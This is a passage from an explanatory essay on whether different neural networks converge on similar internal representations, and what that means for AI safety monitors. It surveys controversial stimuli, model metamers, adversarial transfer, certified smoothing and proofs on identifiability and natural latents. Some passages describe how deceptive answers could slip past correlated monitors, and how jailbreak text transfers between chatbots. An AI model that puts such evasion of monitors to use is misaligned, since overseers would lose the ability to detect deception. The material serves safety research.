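Across the 12 combinations of task and models, the translated lists kept about three quarters of the original accuracy on average, with a range from 54 per cent to all of it. Some of these figures overstate how much the translation preserved because they include correct guesses. In the worst case for sentence pairs, accuracy fell from 65.0 to 44.5 per cent, about two thirds of the original. Guessing would score 33 per cent, so the translation kept only about a third of the improvement over chance.

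Even so, the maps worked far too well on new kinds of text for the match to be an accident of the text used to fit them. Adding 128 examples from the task itself raised accuracy on encyclopedia entries to between 94.1 and 96.5 per cent. An engineer who could collect examples from the new conditions could therefore recover much of the lost accuracy, but a monitor might need examples of a kind of deception that nobody has seen yet.

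Gorbett and Jana also connected one chatbot's last layer to another's output stage, the part that chooses the next token. When they passed the numbers from the last layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B through a linear map into the output stage of Meta's Llama-3-8B, the hybrid answered about 70 per cent of 100 exam questions correctly, roughly the same as Qwen alone. When they used layers from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the networks, it answered none correctly. Among 23 pairs of larger models, the quality of the hybrids' writing depended heavily on how often the two models split text into the same tokens. They concluded that the models share a way of arranging outputs, which is not evidence that the models reason alike.

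This seems to conflict with Usama and Chang's finding that similarity is highest in the earlier layers. The hybrid test may underrate those layers, because it decodes their numbers through an output stage trained only on the last layer. But the test does show that engineers can have a translation that works well between final layers and still lack one for the middle layers, where they often look for concepts such as honesty.

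### Unfamiliar and unusual pictures

In a small informal experiment in 2024, a researcher tried to repeat the Platonic comparison of vision networks on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of things outside the 1,000 categories in standard ImageNet. The researcher reported that the correlations between networks remained strong on these photographs but were much weaker on images of random noise. Readers objected that the write-up did not explain how the correlations had been calculated, so they had to work it out from the code.

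For that reason, the experiment is weak evidence. Its inputs were also only mildly unfamiliar, since a photograph of an unknown object still has edges, shadows and a background. Some vision networks are also trained on a larger version of ImageNet that includes the extra categories.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) lists unsolved puzzles about the Platonic hypothesis, including how the choice of inputs affects similarity between networks. To study this effect, one can score pictures individually. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) did so for 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, using four vision networks with different training goals.

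They rotated each network's whole set of representations to match a shared average as closely as possible. For each picture, they then measured how far each network's representation lay from the average. A picture's *dispersion* is the mean of these distances, so it is low when the four networks represent the picture similarly.

Pictures with low dispersion also produced more agreement between vision networks and language models that were given only the captions. For some pairings, the score was up to twice as high as for random or high-dispersion pictures. Removing the quarter of pictures with the highest dispersion raised the score for every pairing of the four vision networks with 12 language models. A researcher could therefore make convergence look much stronger or weaker by choosing different pictures, without changing the networks or how the score is calculated.

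Disagreement among existing networks might also warn engineers that a new one will differ. Hosseini and colleagues tested this by calculating dispersion from three of the networks and using it to predict how far the fourth would lie from their average. The correlations were between 0.21 and 0.43, so dispersion accounted for about 4 to 18 per cent of the variation. It has some predictive value but would give engineers a poor warning. Two of the four networks had also learned to match pictures with captions, so the pictures all four agreed on may partly be those that are easy to describe.

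### Searching for inputs that split networks

Choosing among a thousand existing pictures is a very limited search. A wider search might find differences between networks that no amount of ordinary data would reveal. Suppose inputs have two features, x and y, that are always equal in ordinary data. Network A represents each input by 2x, and network B represents it by x + y. They agree exactly on ordinary data, so any similarity score measured there would be perfect. But for a constructed input with x = 3 and y = 9, network A gives 6, as it does for the ordinary input x = 3, y = 3, while network B gives 12.

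Good networks are especially likely to look alike on ordinary data. If two image classifiers are each right 99 per cent of the time, they can disagree on at most 2 per cent of the test images, however differently they work. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore built images to make networks disagree. For two networks A and B and two categories, say 7 and 3, they gave each image the score

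min(A's probability for 7, B's probability for 3)

This score is high only when A confidently labels the image a 7 and B confidently labels it a 3. A program started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the image to raise the score. At least one network must be wrong about the final image, so the test doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance.

Golan and colleagues tried this on nine programs that recognised handwritten digits, and showed 30 people 720 of the resulting images. Many pairs of standard networks assigned different digits, with high confidence, to images that looked meaningless to people. Unlike those networks, the program that best matched human judgements modelled how images of each digit vary, but it did not fully explain people's answers.

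Newer versions of the test use realistic images, so an engineer can't dismiss the results on the grounds that nobody will send a monitor meaningless noise. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) compared six networks with the same basic design but different training. Some had learned to identify people, for example, and one had learned to classify everyday objects. The researchers found which pairs of faces each network represented as most alike, and compared the results with judgements from 864 people.

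With randomly chosen computer-generated faces seen from the front, the six networks ranked the pairs similarly, and none matched people significantly better than another. The researchers then searched for sets of faces whose pairs the networks would rank differently. On these sets, each network's layers formed a separate cluster, and two networks matched people significantly worse than the other four. All six also fell further below the level of agreement among people than they had with the random faces.

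This is the most direct evidence that a search can break representational similarity, because the study compared the networks' internal distances and not just their final answers. Guo and colleagues suggest that random faces that differ in shape also tend to differ in colour and texture, so networks that rely on different features still rank them similarly, much as in the example with x and y.

Networks can still disagree after *adversarial training*, in which developers alter training images slightly to fool a network, then teach it to give the right answer anyway. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for images that pairs of networks would classify differently, using four of the best image classifiers trained this way. They used an image generator to keep the images recognisable enough for people to classify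 consistently. They found such images for all six pairs of networks and every combination of eight categories, such as a lion and a race car.

Sixty people then chose between the two categories for each of 1,008 images. Each network matched their choices between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time on the images designed to make it disagree with another network. The average had to be 50 per cent, because the two networks give opposite answers and each person's choice matches exactly one of them. The figures show only that none of the four networks was consistently closer to people than the others.

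Networks that played no part in the search are a more informative test. Seventeen other adversarially trained classifiers matched individual people 67.3 per cent of the time on the same images, while people matched one another 81.3 per cent. The networks had therefore learned something that people share, but much less than their scores on ordinary photographs would lead one to expect.

Adversarial training doesn't reliably make networks agree with each other either. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) found that as adversarially trained networks become more robust, their predictions on ordinary images agree less. They do form their representations in more similar ways, and the paper attributes the disagreement mainly to the final classification layers. According to the paper, similarity scores alone can miss differences that change what a network does.

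### Inputs that one network cannot tell apart

Researchers can also search for differences that a network ignores. In the example with x and y, network A cannot distinguish the input (3, 9) from (3, 3). Vision scientists use the term *metamers* for physically different stimuli that look the same to an observer. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

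Researchers fed a network a photograph and recorded the numbers in one layer. Then they adjusted an image of random noise until it produced almost the same numbers in that layer. Every later layer works only from those numbers, so the network also gave the two images the same label. If people ignored the same differences as the network, they should have recognised the new image too.

People could usually recognise the images for early layers. For the deepest layers of ten standard vision networks, they did little better than chance at choosing among 16 categories, and many of the images looked like noise. Networks that recognise spoken words gave similar results, as did vision networks trained without labels.

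Other networks also mostly failed to recognise these images. Across many networks and layers, the metamers that were hard for people to recognise were also hard for other networks. So each network ignores some differences that other networks don't. The photograph and the noise have almost identical representations in the network that produced the metamer, but unrelated ones in another network. Two networks with high similarity on photographs can therefore disagree about as much as possible on a pair of inputs chosen this way.

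Adversarial training made the metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise, though they were still harder to recognise than natural images. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. A network's robustness to small changes in its input seems partly separate from whether it ignores the same differences that people and other networks ignore.

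Later work has looked for what different networks all ignore. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) made metamers, images adjusted until a network responds to them as it does to an original image, using several networks at once. Other networks then recognised about 42 per cent of the late-layer metamers, compared with less than 20 per cent in most earlier experiments. The method worked best for convolutional networks, which build up an image from small patches, and less well for transformers.

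This result is some of the better evidence that networks share more than a tendency to agree on ordinary data, because the shared part carried over to networks that were not used in the search. But the researchers measured recognition mainly with other networks, so the result is weaker evidence about whether people share it too. Other researchers have extended the method beyond images and sound. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies it to networks that process items and the links between them.

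### When networks share a weakness

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network misclassify it. Soon after researchers discovered such examples in 2013, they found that many also fooled other networks, even some with different designs or training data, which is called *transfer*. Lukas and colleagues note that examples made against a single network often transfer poorly, and that making them against several networks at once improves transfer.

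Transfer is evidence of an unwelcome kind of convergence. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so that a network misclassified them, for instance identifying a cat as a dog, and labelled each one with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to distinguish dogs from cats, although people can't see them. Separate networks learn some of the same patterns because the patterns are in the data.

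So convergence on real features of the world does not guarantee convergence on the features that people use. Convergence also makes agreement between networks less reassuring. Suppose two monitors each miss 1 per cent of deceptive answers. If their errors are independent, both miss 1 in 10,000. If half of the deceptive answers that get past one monitor also get past the other, both miss 1 in 200, which is 50 times as many. Two monitors built on similar representations are likely to be closer to the second figure, particularly if someone is looking for deceptive answers that get past both.

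The tests described above would not catch this. As Golan and colleagues point out, an input that fools two networks in the same way causes no disagreement, so a search for controversial inputs misses it. Researchers need people, or some other source of correct answers, to find such inputs.

Language models also share weaknesses. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found that some text which made openly available chatbots comply with harmful requests also worked on commercial chatbots that had not been used to find it. Developers have since strengthened their defences, but an attacker may still be able to develop an attack on one model that works on another.

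Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, while metamers usually don't. A plausible reason is that the small changes that turn a photograph into an adversarial example use patterns that many networks learned because they were useful in training. The search for a metamer starts from noise and has no limit on its changes, so it can reach inputs for which training did not constrain the networks' responses, and the result then depends on each network's peculiarities.

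### What a certificate can prove

All these tests can show that agreement breaks, but failing to find a break doesn't prove that agreement holds. For a single classifier, a method called *randomised smoothing* can prove something stronger. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to every number in each copy, and runs the classifier on all of them. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier's answer is the category that the classifier chooses most often.

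Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if a category wins a share p of the votes, and p is more than half, it also wins for every input within a distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of the original. Here Φ(z) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this. Distance means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the input.

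The proof works because moving the input by a distance δ also moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap. Even if the classifier's mistakes all lie in the worst possible direction, the winning share cannot fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ)

This stays above one half until δ reaches R. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, R is 1.16, and a change of size 0.5 could reduce the winning share from 99 per cent to 91 per cent at worst. The proof does not depend on how the classifier works, and it covers every change smaller than R. In practice, developers estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate has a small, known chance of being wrong.

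The limit is small for a picture. A standard image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a total distance of 1.16 allows either a larger change to a very few values or a change of only 0.003 to each, which is less than one step of brightness on an ordinary screen. The limit does not cover turning the picture slightly or putting a hat on the person in it. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49 per cent of ImageNet test images against changes of size 0.5. For a new image, the certificate shows only that the answer is stable, since the smoothed classifier could be consistently wrong.

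The same reasoning can be extended to representations. In 2021 Aounon Kumar and Tom Goldstein adapted smoothing to networks with more complicated outputs than a label, such as images. A simple bound for two networks also follows from the mathematics. Suppose that engineers have already translated one network's representations into the other's, and that no representation has a length above 1. If they average each network's representation over the noisy copies, changing the input by δ moves each average by at most about 0.8δ/σ. Two averages that start a distance g apart therefore end up no more than

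g + 1.6δ/σ

apart. With σ = 0.5, g = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.52. By the time δ reaches about 0.56, the limit is 2, which is the greatest distance possible anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing.

This would certify agreement around one input at a time, and only for the smoothed versions of the networks. The usual similarity scores describe a whole collection of inputs and have no such bound. The calibration by Gröger and colleagues guards against chance agreement, but it doesn't limit how far agreement can fall when someone else chooses the inputs.

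Even a much larger radius would not cover the faces that split Guo and colleagues' networks, or a completely reworded deceptive answer, because these can be far from any tested input when measured number by number. A useful certificate for a monitor would have to cover all inputs with a given meaning, such as every way of telling a particular lie, and no one has a mathematical description of that set.

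## What do the existing explanations of convergence prove?

Researchers have several partial explanations of convergence, some with proofs. Every proof assumes a simplified network, an idealised world or an ideal learner, so readers have to judge how much of it applies to real networks. For a safety monitor, it also matters whether a proof covers every input or only typical ones.

Huh and colleagues gave three informal reasons to expect convergence. A network that has to do many tasks has fewer suitable representations to choose from than one that does only a few. A larger network can get closer to the best representation, if there is one. And training tends to favour simple solutions. These reasons are plausible, but they don't imply any particular degree of similarity, so a low similarity score could hardly refute them.

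### Networks with random weights

The simplest proof is about untrained networks, whose weights are random and stay fixed. A layer's measure of the similarity between two inputs is an average over its neurons. As the layer gets wider, this average settles towards a fixed value, just as the share of heads does over many coin flips. With 10,000 neurons, it is typically within about 0.01 of that value. Two wide layers whose weights are drawn at random from the same distribution therefore give nearly the same similarity for a pair of inputs, even though they share no weights.

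Simon and colleagues include this effect among the explanations of convergence and cite Rahimi and Recht's 2007 paper. The same effect may be why Usama and Chang found that untrained language models resembled each other so strongly.

For some kinds of random feature, Rahimi and Recht also proved a worst-case bound over all pairs of inputs in a bounded region. But the number of neurons it requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of values in the input, and the bound no longer applies once the layer is trained.

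### Similarity from co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues also made a mathematical argument about trained networks. They imagine a world that consists of a sequence of separate events, which networks can observe as pictures, sentences or something else. The *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of two events measures how much more often they occur close together than chance would predict:

PMI(a, b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

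If dogs and leads each make up 1 per cent of observations and occur independently, 0.01 per cent of nearby pairs would be a dog followed by a lead. If the actual figure is 0.1 per cent, it is ten times higher, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln 10, or about 2.3.

In *contrastive learning*, a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. The best possible guess depends on the ratio inside the logarithm. Suppose that the network bases its guess on the dot product of the two representations, which means multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the results. It then does best when

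dot product of a and b = PMI(a, b) + a constant

If every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share either, the relationship is called *bijective*. In that case, pictures occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences do, so a vision network and a language network would learn the same table of similarities (apart from the constant) without training on each other's data.

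The argument also requires unlimited data, perfect training and a world smooth enough for dot products to reproduce the PMI. Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They built one representation from how often colours appeared near each other in photographs, and took others from language models. The colours were laid out in roughly the same way in each representation, and the layouts resembled human colour perception.

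The weakest assumption is the bijection, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. The caption "a car" fits both red cars and blue cars, so a language network has one point where a vision network has many. In the other direction, it is hard to imagine a picture that conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues suggest that the information shared by the two kinds of data would then limit how closely the networks can agree. This fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that vision and language models agree on broad categories and much less on details, but nobody has a formula for the limit.

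The PMI explanation doesn't prove anything about convergence on unfamiliar inputs, because PMI is a property of the training data. If an event never occurred in training, the formula gives zero divided by zero.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) used co-occurrence to make more specific predictions. Researchers had already noticed that language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. The paper proved why this happens in word embeddings, simple models that give each word a single list of numbers and learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. The proof's main condition is *translation symmetry*, which means that how often two months appear together, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart they are in the year.

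The four seasons show how this makes a circle. Suppose that a season's co-occurrence score, which is close to its PMI, is 1 with itself, 0.2 with each neighbouring season and −0.6 with the opposite one. The dot products of the embeddings match these scores. Centring the four points at zero subtracts the average score, 0.2, from each, which leaves 0.8, 0 and −0.8. Four arrows of equal length have these dot products if they point north, east, south and west. The seasons therefore lie on a circle in calendar order.

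The theory predicts an open curve for historical years, which don't repeat in a cycle, and something like a map for places. These predictions matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia and largely matched the internal representations of large language models, which the proof does not cover. If the shapes come from the statistics of language, different models would share them because they were trained on similar text.

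Karkada and colleagues then deleted every co-occurrence between one month and another from the Wikipedia data, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the time of year, so they carry enough information to recover the order of the months. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help. They also proved that in a simplified model the seasonal pattern gets stronger as the number of seasonal words grows. Deleting a fixed number of entries, such as the 144 for pairs of months, therefore matters less when there are more seasonal words.

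This is one of the few results in the area about tampering, but it covers only a small change to the training data. It gives no protection against a strange prompt or against someone who changes how all the seasonal words are used. The theory also gives each word one fixed representation, whereas a language model can use context to tell the month of May from the verb "may". Finally, the theory relies on a natural distance between months or places, and honesty has no obvious equivalent.

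### Why training might choose the same solution

Two networks can compute exactly the same outputs but have different internal representations. This is easiest to see in a *deep linear network*, where each layer only multiplies its input by a table of weights. For example, a two-layer network could pass on two features unchanged by multiplying both by 1 in each layer. A second network could multiply the first feature by 10 in its first layer and by 0.1 in its second, and its outputs would be identical. But between the layers, differences in the first feature would be ten times as large in the second network, so an input could have different nearest neighbours in the two networks.

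Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, showed that the usual training method can nevertheless favour one solution. *Stochastic gradient descent* calculates each step from a small random sample of the data. On average, this noise acts like a penalty, so that training minimises roughly

average error + η × average squared gradient

where η is the learning rate and the gradient measures how strongly a single example pulls on the weights. If the two features vary equally, and so do the random errors in the target outputs, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. For the even network this is 1² + 1² + 1² + 1², or 4. For the lopsided one it is 10² + 1² + 0.1² + 1², or 102.01. The even network has the much smaller penalty.

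The theorem applies to two networks even if they differ in depth and width, have different fixed linear layers before and after their trainable ones, and train on different linear transformations of the same inputs. If both train with a very small learning rate and reach the minimum of the error plus the penalty, every trainable layer of one represents the inputs in the same way as every trainable layer of the other, apart from a rotation and a change of scale. This result doesn't depend on any of Huh's three reasons. The candidate solutions all compute the same function, and the noise in training determines which one a network reaches.

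Ziyin and Chuang list six things that break the result:

- Weight decay, a common setting that penalises large weights directly. Suppose that one network receives a feature multiplied by 100. With weight decay and no noise penalty, the middle of a two-layer network still has that feature multiplied by 10, whereas under the theorem the stretching would disappear.
- Infinitely small training steps, which remove the penalty and leave the result dependent on the random starting point.
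- Different transformations of the target outputs.
- Training that gets stuck before it reaches the best solution.
- Data in which each network sees features that the other doesn't.
- A shared solution in a place so sharply curved that training can't settle there. This is the 2/η limit that Cohen and colleagues found.

Real networks usually meet several of these conditions at once. They also aren't linear, although *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), which first gave the proof, points out that a nonlinear network behaves approximately like a linear one when its weights are small. A less obvious gap is that the middle layers in the theorem's solution agree partly because they only rotate their input, while the first and last layers do the useful computation.

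In the linear model, the agreement extends to unfamiliar and hostile inputs if the training data varies in every direction, because such data determines a linear function everywhere. If two features x and y are always equal in training, as in the earlier example of networks that computed 2x and x + y, the data can't determine what happens when they differ. A nonlinear network is far less constrained away from its training data, even when that data varies in every direction.

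### Recovering the variables behind the data

Another group of proofs comes from *identifiability theory*, which studies when data are enough to determine the hidden variables that produced them. Suppose every picture comes from a hidden list of numbers, such as an object's position, size and colour. If two networks each learn an invertible linear function of that list, their representations must be linear functions of each other.

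Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved that an ordinary classifier can learn such a function. They assume that the hidden lists lie on a sphere and cluster around one centre for each class, that different lists never produce the same picture, and that training reaches the lowest possible loss. For two equally common classes with centres v₁ and v₂, the log of the ratio of their correct probabilities is κ(v₁ − v₂)·z, where z is the hidden list and κ measures how tight the clusters are. The network calculates the same quantity as β(w₁ − w₂)·f, where f is its representation, w₁ and w₂ are its weights for the two classes and β is a scaling factor. At the lowest possible loss the two must match:

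κ(v₁ − v₂)·z = β(w₁ − w₂)·f

With enough classes whose centres point in different directions, these equations force f to be a linear function of z.

In simulations with 5 hidden variables and 100 classes, a linear formula recovered the variables with an R² of 0.998. This fell to 0.821 with 20 variables, and to 0.655 with 5 variables in much tighter clusters. Both cases met the assumptions about the data, so practical training evidently did not fully reach the ideal solution. One kind of data that broke the assumptions still gave 0.996. Nobody knows the true hidden variables for real photographs, so Reizinger and colleagues could only check whether networks encoded labels supplied by people, such as whether a picture was darker than usual. The networks mostly did encode them.

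This theorem has an advantage over the one for linear networks, because it connects a representation to whatever produced the data and not just to another network. It would rule out two networks agreeing on something unrelated to the data's source, but it wouldn't ensure that the hidden variables were ones people use.

The theorem assumes clusters that give every point on the sphere some probability, so in principle it covers even very rare combinations of hidden variables. It doesn't cover pictures that the assumed process could never produce, which probably include many of the noise-like metamers that Feather and colleagues made.

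*Position* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges a gap between identifiability theory and practice. Most identifiability theorems assume unlimited data and complete training, and most cover only new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. A few extend to unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts. The paper cites evidence that larger datasets seem to help models handle unfamiliar inputs because the datasets already contain similar examples. It concludes that there is still no definitive mathematical answer to when and why representations converge.

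### When outputs are only nearly equal

Many classifiers and language models end by taking the dot product of the input's final representation with a vector for each possible label or token, then turning the results into probabilities. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their representations and label vectors are varied enough, each model's final representation is a linear transformation of the other's.

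Real models never assign exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied models that nearly match in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* They measured the mismatch by *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and proved that a small divergence does not guarantee similar representations.

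Suppose that two models look at a picture of a cat:

| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9999 | 0.00009 | 0.00001 |
| Model B | 0.9999 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 |

The KL divergence is only 0.00018, so the models would look identical on almost any test. But A gives "dog" nine times the probability of "ship", and B does the reverse. The final representation has to produce the ratios between all the probabilities, including the tiny ones, so the two models can represent the cat quite differently.

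For the proof, Nielsen and colleagues took one model's clusters of inputs and rearranged them to make a second model. They then lengthened the label vectors, which makes both models more confident:

| Length of label vectors | KL divergence | Similarity (1 is the maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The outputs became almost identical while the representations stayed as different as before. Two models can therefore both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss even if their representations do not resemble each other at all.

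To test whether this also happens in practice, Nielsen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They limited each final representation to two numbers. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, and another placed them between cars and horses. The two networks had nearly equal losses (1.19 and 1.18), but their representations had a similarity of only 0.55. This shows that equally good networks can represent the same pictures differently. It supports the theorem itself less strongly, because the networks' outputs were not close (the KL divergence was about 1.1) and real networks use far more than two numbers.

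Nielsen and colleagues also found a stricter measure of distance between outputs, which guarantees similar representations when the distance is small enough. It compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so that unlikely labels count too. If two models' outputs are within ε of each other, and their final representations contain M numbers, the dissimilarity between the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε. With two numbers, the bound is useful only if ε is below 0.25, but the CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55. With 1,000 numbers, ε would have to be below 0.0005. Representations may be similar even when outputs are not this close. In simulated tasks, wider networks had both closer outputs and more similar representations, even where the bound was too loose to guarantee similarity.

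For a monitor, this means matching behaviour on tests is poor evidence that a concept has stayed in the same place. The positive result doesn't protect the monitor from hostile inputs either, because it bounds dissimilarity only over a whole distribution of inputs. It also doesn't apply to the middle layers, for which no comparable identifiability theorem exists.

### Natural latents

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a broader claim, about minds in general. The philosopher W.V.O. Quine popularised a difficulty for any such claim, which is that two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one agent can still be sure that its variable has a counterpart in another agent's model.

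They start by splitting the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A *latent*, Λ, is a variable that an agent uses to explain the observations but doesn't observe directly. It is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). For anyone who knows Λ, neither part contains further information about the other.
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

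The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on how to split the observations. Each has a latent that satisfies mediation. They must also agree on the observed data, in the sense that their models give the same probability to every possible observation:

P(X₁, X₂ | Alice's model) = P(X₁, X₂ | Bob's model)

Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

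The proof starts by fixing the value of Bob's latent. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But redundancy makes them always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant. Alice's latent therefore has just one value for each value of Bob's. For the converse, Bob can use all of X₁ as his latent, since it trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂, which is redundancy.

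If Bob's latent is also natural, the two latents determine each other. The theorem also allows small errors in both conditions, which matters because few interesting cases meet them exactly. It still requires the two agents' predictions to be equal.

### Two blocks of coin flips

Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability b, and every value of b is equally likely to begin with. Let X₁ be the first 1,000 flips and X₂ the next 1,000. Mediation holds exactly, because someone who knows b learns nothing about X₂ from X₁.

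Redundancy holds approximately, because one block is enough to estimate b with a standard error of √(b(1 − b)/1,000), which is at most about 0.016. If b is 0.6, for example, the blocks might contain 612 and 591 heads and give estimates of 0.612 and 0.591. Alice might describe the coin by its bias, b, and Bob by its odds, b/(1 − b), but each could calculate the other's variable from their own.

No finite number of flips determines b exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a simpler variable, the median of the first block, which is essentially whether heads or tails came up more often. The second block nearly always has the same majority, unless b is close to one half. Given the second block, the uncertainty about the first block's majority averages 0.058 bits, so their theorem implies that b determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. But the majority isn't a natural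 latent either, because it doesn't mediate between the blocks. Even when we know that the majority is heads, 900 heads in one block still suggests that the other will have about 900 rather than 600.

Now suppose someone swaps the coin after the first block for another with an unrelated bias. The second block contains no information about the first coin, so redundancy fails. The two blocks are independent, so the only variable that meets both conditions is a constant, which is useless.

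If the first coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the blocks will contain about 900 heads in all. Alice, who doesn't know about the swap, estimates a single bias of 0.45 with a standard error of 0.011. Her estimate is more than 13 standard errors away from the bias of either coin. Bob, who watched the swap, uses two biases. His predictions no longer match Alice's, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

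The other condition can also fail, for example if someone fakes the second block by copying the first. Either block still reveals the bias, but the blocks are no longer independent given the bias.

| Second block | Does the first coin's bias mediate? | Which blocks reveal it? | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same coin | Yes | Both, to within about 0.016 | The bias, approximately |
| New coin | Yes | Only the first | Only a constant |
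| Copy of the first block | No | Both, to within about 0.016 | The whole sequence of 1,000 results |

In all three cases, each block looks normal on its own (assuming the new coin's bias was also equally likely to take any value). Only the relationship between the blocks has changed. A natural latent belongs to a particular joint distribution, and Wentworth and Lorell note that some distributions don't have one. An opponent could therefore destroy a natural latent without making any single part of the data look suspicious.

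The theorem also needs more work before it could apply to neural networks. It guarantees that a translation exists, but the translation could be too complicated for anyone to find, and it need not be the kind of linear formula that engineers usually try. Nor does it prove that networks learn natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give intuitive reasons why they might. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, which should suit a system that can pass on only limited information. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, which should suit a system that must work with some inputs missing. These are reasonable guesses, but the claim that many kinds of mind will learn the same summaries is still a hypothesis.

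### The observer's choices in an ideal gas

In a gas at equilibrium, temperature is approximately a natural latent. An observer can estimate it from any chunk of reasonable size, and once they know it, the details of one chunk give them almost no information about those of another some distance away. Estimating the temperature from the energies of N molecules gives a relative error of about √(2/(3N)). A cubic millimetre of air contains roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, so the error is about five parts in a billion.

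One objection is that even here the temperature appears only after an observer has chosen how large the chunks are and how to divide the gas. A chunk of ten molecules would give an error of 26 per cent. If X₁ is the positions of all the molecules in an ideal gas in a fixed container, and X₂ is their velocities, the temperature cannot be inferred from X₁, so redundancy fails. The result also depends on what the observer already knows. If the observer has set the temperature with a thermostat, it is a known constant and there is nothing left to infer.

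The physicist E.T. Jaynes gave an example in which the choice of variables affects entropy. He imagined two kinds of argon that nobody can yet tell apart. Chemists who mixed them would find no change in entropy. Later chemists, who had discovered a substance that dissolved only one kind, would calculate that the same mixing raised it. If even the entropy of a simple gas depends on which differences an observer takes into account, it seems optimistic to expect every capable mind to find "honesty" in its data.

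Defenders of natural latents can answer that these choices matter less than they seem to. Once the distribution and the split are fixed, any two natural latents determine each other, so they differ only in labeling, like Celsius and kelvins. Many different splits also lead to the same variable. An observer could compare the left and right halves of the container, the top and bottom, or a thousand separate cubes, and would find the temperature each time. Dividing the gas into positions and velocities doesn't produce an alternative to temperature, because those two parts are independent and share only a constant. Jaynes's two groups of chemists disagree because they can observe different things, and would calculate the same entropy if they had the same instruments.

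This is a good answer for gases. Molecules interact over short distances, so almost any physical observer will meet the gas in local chunks. It is less convincing for the concepts that matter in AI safety, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on a split, and nobody has shown that people and networks would agree on one for honesty. One possible split treats a speaker's answers on different subjects as the separate parts and honesty as the variable they share. But if a speaker tells the truth about everything except one important subject, then, as with the swapped coin, checking any number of answers on the other subjects reveals nothing about that one.

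## Can convergence be used safely before there is a theory of it?

No existing proof covers the large networks that companies deploy, so anyone who relies on convergence in the next few years will have only measurements to go on. Engineers, doctors and navies have also relied on patterns they couldn't explain. Some learned to do so safely, usually after many deaths, while the Royal Navy lost a working cure for scurvy and took years to notice.

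### Steam boilers

In the first half of the nineteenth century, boilers often exploded on American steamboats, usually at or near a dock. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that these explosions killed about 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848.

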